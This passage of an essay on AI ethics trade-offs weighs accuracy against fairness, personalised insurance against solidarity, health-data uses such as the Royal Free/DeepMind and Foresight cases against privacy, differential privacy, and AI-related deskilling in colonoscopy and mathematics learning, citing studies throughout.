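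Sometimes accuracy and fairness improve together. American counties tax homes according to their estimated value, but assessors often have little data, so they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, and owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) used data on 26 million sales to compare simple valuation models with models that had more information about each property. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

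In a harder test, Smith and colleagues examined whether counties could improve on their current valuations. They added public census data about neighbourhoods to those valuations in 1,619 counties. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

These valuations could be improved a lot, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold where assessors already use very good models. Even in property tax, more accuracy does not guarantee more fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can make valuations more accurate on average while shifting the tax burden towards poorer owners.

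In many cases, the conflict between accuracy and fairness is a dilemma in practice, which better data or a different model can reduce. It is a false dilemma if an organisation could already do better on both, as many counties apparently could. Demographic parity is an exception, because when base rates differ, enforcing it reduces accuracy however good the predictions are.

### When a less accurate model makes better decisions

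In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that people too readily treat a trade-off between two measurements of a model as a trade-off between the values they are meant to represent. A model that scores lower on accuracy may still help people make more accurate and fairer decisions.

Accuracy can threaten fairness when a model predicts the wrong thing. Developers of a healthcare algorithm wanted to find patients with severe needs but trained it to predict spending on care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, partly because of existing injustices. If the developers had corrected for this, the model might have predicted spending less accurately but would have been better at finding sick people. COMPAS may have a similar problem, since ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct,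 the difference in base rates partly reflects policing.

The tension can also arise when a person makes a decision with help from a model. In an earlier version of the paper, Fazelpour imagines a doctor who sees equal numbers of two types of patient and can choose between two algorithms. The figures measure prediction error, so lower is better.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
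| Algorithm 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Algorithm 1 is more accurate on its own. But if the doctor handles type 2 patients and leaves type 1 to the algorithm, the average error is 0.475 with algorithm 1 and 0.45 with algorithm 2. Algorithm 2 works better with the doctor because it makes fewer errors on type 1 patients, where the doctor is weak. This assumes that someone knows which patients the doctor and the algorithm each handle better and divides the work accordingly, which real hospitals may find difficult.

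The long-term effects of pursuing parity can be worse or better than the immediate ones. A bank that approves more loans for a disadvantaged group to reach parity may lend to people who can't repay. Their defaults then damage their credit records and widen the original gap. In hiring, a move towards parity may reduce a team's performance at first but improve it later, because diverse teams can draw on more perspectives.

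On this view, a trade-off between measurements represents a real trade-off between values only if the measurements capture what people care about and the conflict remains once the model is part of a working institution. The test is sensible, but applying it takes much more evidence than comparing two scores. Organisations can also easily use it as an excuse, since almost any loss might lead to a gain later. Fazelpour accepts that the approach also reveals new conflicts. For example, letting more people contest a decision can improve it but delay it.

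### Insurance and the value of not knowing

The tension between personalisation and solidarity had received less attention by 2019. Solidarity here means citizens' willingness to help one another through misfortunes beyond their control. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that public commitments to healthcare or unemployment support depend on uncertainty about who will fall ill or lose their job. People share the risk because any of them might need help.

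Suppose 100 people know that ten of them will each need £10,000 of care next year, but not which ten. If everyone pays £1,000, the money covers all the care. An algorithm then picks out 20 people, eight of whom will need care. Before adding its own costs and profit, a company that prices by risk would charge each of these 20 people £4,000 and each of the other 80 £250.

The total cost of care is still £100,000, so the prediction has only changed how much each person pays. Eighty people save £750 each and 20 pay £3,000 more, including 12 who will turn out to need nothing. Better prediction would widen this gap, and a perfect algorithm would leave ten people with a bill of £10,000 each and the other 90 with no reason to buy insurance. Greater accuracy would reduce the harm from mistakes in the bail case, but here it would end the sharing of risk.

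Competition could produce this result even if most insurers disliked it. If one company offers the 80 low-risk people cover for £250, they have a reason to leave any insurer that charges everyone £1,000. If they do, that insurer keeps only the 20 people whose care costs £80,000 in total, and has to raise its price to £4,000 or lose money.

Whittlestone and colleagues imagine the same process weakening public services. In their example, a company uses detailed data to forecast people's medical, educational and care needs, and sells them personalised treatment. Advantaged people benefit and stop seeing why they should support those with greater needs.

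### Sharing risks that people can predict

Governments can stop insurers from using what they know. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act forbids health insurers to charge people more because they are already ill. The EU's highest court ruled in 2011 that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums for the same cover. But banning risk-based prices doesn't by itself stop low-risk people from leaving. If the 80 low-risk people learned the algorithm's prediction themselves, they could decide that £1,000 was too much and drop out. Tax-funded services prevent this because people have to contribute even if they know their risk is low.

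So risk-pooling can survive accurate prediction if the law requires people to take part. But laws need political support, and in the example 80 out of 100 voters would save money by repealing this one. The concern in the roadmap then depends on whether people who expect to pay more than they receive would still vote for the system.

People might still share health costs when individual risks are predictable, because solidarity may rest on more than uncertainty. In *Solidarity in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2017), which the roadmap cites, Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx describe solidarity as a commitment to bear costs for others whom people recognise as similar to themselves in a relevant way. A healthy taxpayer may want to help someone with diabetes as a fellow patient, parent or citizen, without expecting to develop the disease. Public health systems already cover many people whose high costs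 are predictable. Uncertainty also extends beyond a one-year forecast, since someone at low risk now will grow old and may have a sick child.

These points weaken the claim that risk-pooling depends on ignorance, but ignorance may still contribute to it. Self-interest and fellow feeling currently support the same policies, so it is hard to tell how much support would remain if precise forecasts removed the self-interest. Researchers could test this by telling some people their predicted costs and then asking everyone how much they would pay towards a shared fund.

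Personalised care is easier to reconcile with solidarity than personalised prices are. Suppose the 100 people keep sharing the costs but use the algorithm to offer the 20 high-risk people a prevention programme at £500 each. The programme would cost £10,000. If it prevented three of the eight cases, it would save £30,000, and everyone's payment would fall to £800. For care, the choice between personalisation and solidarity may be a false dilemma. Pricing presents a true dilemma because charging each person according to their own predicted cost is incompatible with sharing that cost, although a society can choose not to use risk-based prices.

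### Personalised political messages

Personalisation could also affect citizenship through the information people see. Whittlestone and colleagues asked how far tailored messages change attitudes, and complained that the evidence was mostly sensationalist headlines. They doubted many of the claims about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that said it could target voters by personality.

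To answer their question, researchers have to compare tailored messages with equally good untailored ones, because a message may persuade people by being well argued. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. Training and prompting the chatbots to be persuasive increased their persuasiveness much more than tailoring the arguments to each person did.

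That is somewhat reassuring about manipulation through personal data, but not about persuasive chatbots in general. It also doesn't address the roadmap's other concern, that citizens may no longer share the same sphere of information. A tailored message may be no more persuasive than a general one, but opponents and journalists can't easily answer a claim they never see. Publishing political messages with their intended audiences would make such claims easier to answer, which suggests this part of the tension is a dilemma in practice.

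## When do better services and convenience threaten privacy and self-actualisation?

### The hospital example and the Royal Free

The other two tensions concern how individuals live. Whittlestone and colleagues illustrate the conflict between better services and privacy with a hypothetical public hospital that is short of money. The hospital gives a private company access to data on patients' scans, behaviour and medical histories, and in return the company supplies an algorithm that makes doctors much better at diagnosing dangerous conditions. To work, the algorithm needs large amounts of data that organisations can pass on to one another. As a result, nobody can easily foresee what the company will do with the records, promise patients privacy or obtain their meaningful consent.

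Whittlestone and colleagues cite the case of the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London. Inside Privacy reports that in September 2015 the trust agreed to let DeepMind, Google's AI company, process about 1.6 million partial patient records that identified the patients. The trust sent the first records that October and continued a live feed until September 2017. DeepMind used the data to develop Streams, an app for identifying and treating patients with acute kidney injury. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024), the contract also allowed uses beyond direct patient care.

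In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the trust had broken the law. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explains that the trust had not adequately informed patients, who would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The regulator asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. It imposed no fine, and Streams could go on using the data. According to SecurityWeek, the ICO made no specific demands of DeepMind because the law at the time held the hospital responsible.

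Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw the case out in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024. One person can sue for a whole group in this way only if everyone in it has the "same interest", so the judges had to consider the weakest claim any member might have. They imagined someone who had visited the hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and whose record did not name the condition. Some patients might also have posted about their visit on social media. Because a person like that could lose, the joint claim failed. The Court of Appeal still accepted that patients can normally expect privacy for identifiable information in their medical notes, so its ruling does not show that the trust and DeepMind acted acceptably.

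The law firm A&O Shearman gave a similar reason why there was no fine, which would have required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Both legal tests suit privacy better than informational autonomy. A patient who never hears that their data was transferred has no control over the transfer, even though they feel no distress about it.

The choice between the app and openness with patients at the Royal Free looks like a false dilemma. An app that warns doctors about failing kidneys does not depend on keeping patients uninformed, and the Information Commissioner said the trust could have been far more transparent.

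### A model trained on 57 million people's records

A more recent NHS project protected the data much better but still had problems. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a training set of more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers used de-identified records inside a secure NHS system, and neither the data nor the trained model could leave it. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

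NHS England paused the project in 2025, after the doctors' union and the professional body for general practitioners (GPs) said nobody had told them it was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*). They objected to the purpose the data was being used for, and the chair of the professional body wanted to be sure that no one was using it "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

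The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that the official register of data uses contained only one relevant line, from 2020, which could not have described a project that began in 2023. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that no one has since submitted Foresight for approval. The group also argues that the de-identified records are still personal data, and that a large model can contain patient data in a form nobody can check. The group campaigns against this kind of use, but its complaint about purpose matches the doctors'.

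NHS England says that data on the whole population lets Foresight cover minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets miss. Letting patients refuse would lose some of that coverage. If 5% refused at random, the loss would be small, with a group of 10,000 falling to 9,500 and a group of 20 falling to 19. The loss would be serious if refusals clustered, for example if half of the 20 refused because they had a stigmatised condition they wanted to keep private.

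### What differential privacy can protect

The roadmap's example of a technical remedy is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. The idea is to add random noise to whatever an organisation publishes, so that the result would look almost the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data. Formally, a procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

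Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any published result at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the result can therefore learn very little about whether that person was in the data or what their record contained.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so the standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a scale of 1/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1.

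| | 10,000 patients | 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 14 | 14 |
| As a share of the true count | 0.14% | 71% |
| Chance that the result is wrong by at least half | practically zero | 37% |
| Chance that the result is below zero | practically zero | 7% |

The noise barely affects the count for the common disease but ruins the count for the rare one. The hospital could raise ε to 1, which cuts the standard deviation to 1.4, but then one person's record could make some results 2.7 times as likely. Publishing more figures also weakens privacy. Ten counts from the same patients, each with an ε of 0.1, can together reveal as much as one count with an ε of 1. Somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for accuracy, and people with rare conditions lose the most from strong protection.

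For large groups, differential privacy makes much of the conflict between useful statistics and confidentiality a dilemma in practice, which engineers can largely solve. But it would not have helped with Streams, because a doctor has to know whose kidneys are failing. It also does not hide general facts. If a differentially private study finds that smokers are more likely to fall ill, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not she took part.

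It also gives patients no say. A hospital could publish perfectly private statistics for a purpose its patients detest, without asking them. Adding noise during training could reduce the risk that Foresight memorises someone's record, but the GPs would still object that people had supplied the data for Covid-19 research.

On informational autonomy, the evidence suggests that telling people how their data is used poses a false dilemma, since a health service can announce every use and lose little. Letting people refuse seems to pose a true dilemma, because the service can't guarantee a model trained on everyone's records if anyone can opt out. Nyrup's point about contact-tracing apps applies here too, since each person's choice affects how well the service works for others.

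### The all-purpose assistant

Whittlestone and colleagues illustrate the tension between convenience and self-actualisation with an imagined automated personal assistant that can translate between languages, answer any scientific question in moments and produce art or literature for its user's pleasure. In their scenario, people gain unprecedented access to what human civilisation has made, but they no longer need to practise and develop these skills themselves. Over time the practices become uniform, leaving only a set menu of options ranked by convenience and popularity.

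By 2026 this example is less hypothetical, since AI systems translate well, answer many scientific questions, and write and draw on request. Unlike the assistant in the example, AI agents also carry out tasks with many steps, so a user can ask one to plan and book a holiday and leave most of the choices to it. Since self-actualisation means realising one's own life plans, handing over decisions affects it more directly than handing over a skill such as translation.

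The example combines three claims that need separate evidence. People may lose skills they already have, they may never learn new ones, and what they produce may become more alike. A translator who stops practising can probably regain the skill, while a child who never learned a second language would have to start from the beginning. Culture could also become more uniform even if everyone kept their skills, because they all started from the same suggestions.

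### Do existing skills decay?

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots as the doctor looks. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After the doctors had started using AI for some patients, the figure for examinations without it was 22.4% of 648.

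That is a large drop, but the study only compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from such designs as hypotheses to test further.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

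| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after having AI than before. Six doctors declined, five improved and two stayed about the same.

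The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

The two studies may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, doctors would perform worse just after a hospital's AI system failed, but the loss would not be permanent.

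Hospitals could try to preserve the skill by having doctors work without AI some of the time, but this might harm patients. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital with similar results left AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients, about 14 of them would leave with no adenoma found when AI would have revealed one. Most of the extra adenomas in the trial were small, and the researchers did not measure cancer or deaths, so the real harm may be much lower. Experienced doctors like the Norwegian ones gained nothing from AI, so their patients would lose nothing if they practised without it. The evidence so far suggests a dilemma in practice, though the size of the conflict is uncertain.

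### Do people stop learning?

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because it comes from an experiment. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One version worked like an ordinary chatbot. The other had instructions designed to protect learning by making students work through problems with its help. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum for three grades.

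| | Practice with AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | Loss largely gone |

Both columns compare the students with classmates who never had access. The researchers conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the students copied its answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them, and misjudged how much they had learned. That misjudgement weakens the idea that people will notice the problem and adjust by themselves.

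The tutoring version shows that the damage depends on design, so this part of the tension looks like a dilemma in practice, and a false dilemma for a school that can already use a better tool. But students who did more than twice as well on practice problems with the tutor did not keep that advantage on the test. The researchers also decided which version each class got, whereas a student at home who wants to finish quickly can choose the plain chatbot, which is more convenient but teaches less.

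AI can sometimes help people learn a skill that they later use without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared conventionally trained doctors with doctors who had trained while AI marked the screen. Those who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies on their own. The study was retrospective and had only six doctors, so it is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Trainees still have to look for themselves when a mark shows them where to look, whereas a student who gets the whole solution from a chatbot has nothing to practise.

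### Does culture become more uniform?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

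Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI's ideas, but the resulting stories resembled one another more than the stories that people wrote alone. Whittlestone and colleagues' third lens is meant to reveal this conflict between local and global effects.

The experiment only partly supports the worry about uniformity, because all the ideas came from one model and the writers had a short task with no reason to develop their own style. It is weak evidence about novelists, or about how a culture changes over decades. Using several models, or asking one for unusual ideas, might restore some of the variety. Uniformity would then be another dilemma in practice, but a hard one to solve, because no individual user gains much by making culture as a whole more diverse.

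### Are dignity and self-actualisation too vague to weigh?

Someone deciding whether to automate a task can estimate the hours it would save, but there is no comparable figure for dignity. Whittlestone and colleagues make this worse by using "dignity" and "self-actualisation" almost interchangeably in the roadmap. Dignity often means a standing that everyone has regardless of ability, so in that sense a person who can't translate or paint has lost none of it. They partly concede this objection by listing both terms among the concepts that need more analysis.

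Their definition of self-actualisation is more useful. It focuses on the capacities people need to carry out their own plans, and researchers can measure many of these, as the studies of doctors and students do. But the measurements can't show whether a loss matters. A 17% lower mathematics score is a serious setback for someone who wants to be an engineer and may mean little to someone who doesn't. The objection that nobody can weigh self-actualisation on a single scale is therefore correct, but people making decisions about a technology can still consider which capacities it weakens and who needs them.

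Some of this tension would remain however much technology improved. If part of the value of playing the violin well comes from having worked at it for years, no device can provide that value while sparing the person the work. For such activities the conflict is a true dilemma, but usually a mild one, because people who own a music player can still take violin lessons.

### Who should decide which skills stay human?

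Whittlestone and colleagues say that a true dilemma here would require judging "what kinds of skills should always remain in human hands" and rejecting some automation as a result. In their companion paper, they hope that people might draw a clear line between the contexts where they want automation and those where they don't.

This sounds paternalistic. An adult who would rather use a translation app than learn Spanish may have better plans for those hours, and forbidding the app for the sake of her self-actualisation would override the autonomy that self-actualisation is supposed to include. Whittlestone and colleagues acknowledge that automation can also open up activities to people who were previously excluded. Someone who can't hold a brush may make pictures for the first time with an image generator, and a rule against automating art would take that away.

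Whittlestone and colleagues again call for public deliberation, partly because groups differ over what a task is worth. They note that feminists in the 1960s and 1970s had to argue that housework and childcare counted as labour at all. A panel without the people who do most of that work could easily misjudge which parts are drudgery and which matter to those people.

Consultation improves the decision but doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism, because a majority can be paternalistic too. The reason for protecting a skill matters more than who was consulted. A hospital that requires its doctors to practise without AI is protecting patients in case the system fails, which is no more paternalistic than requiring pilots to practise emergency landings. Schools already make children learn things they would rather skip. The case for a ban is very weak for adults' own pastimes, and it would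 usually be enough to make a version of the tool that teaches as easy to find as one that does the task for them.
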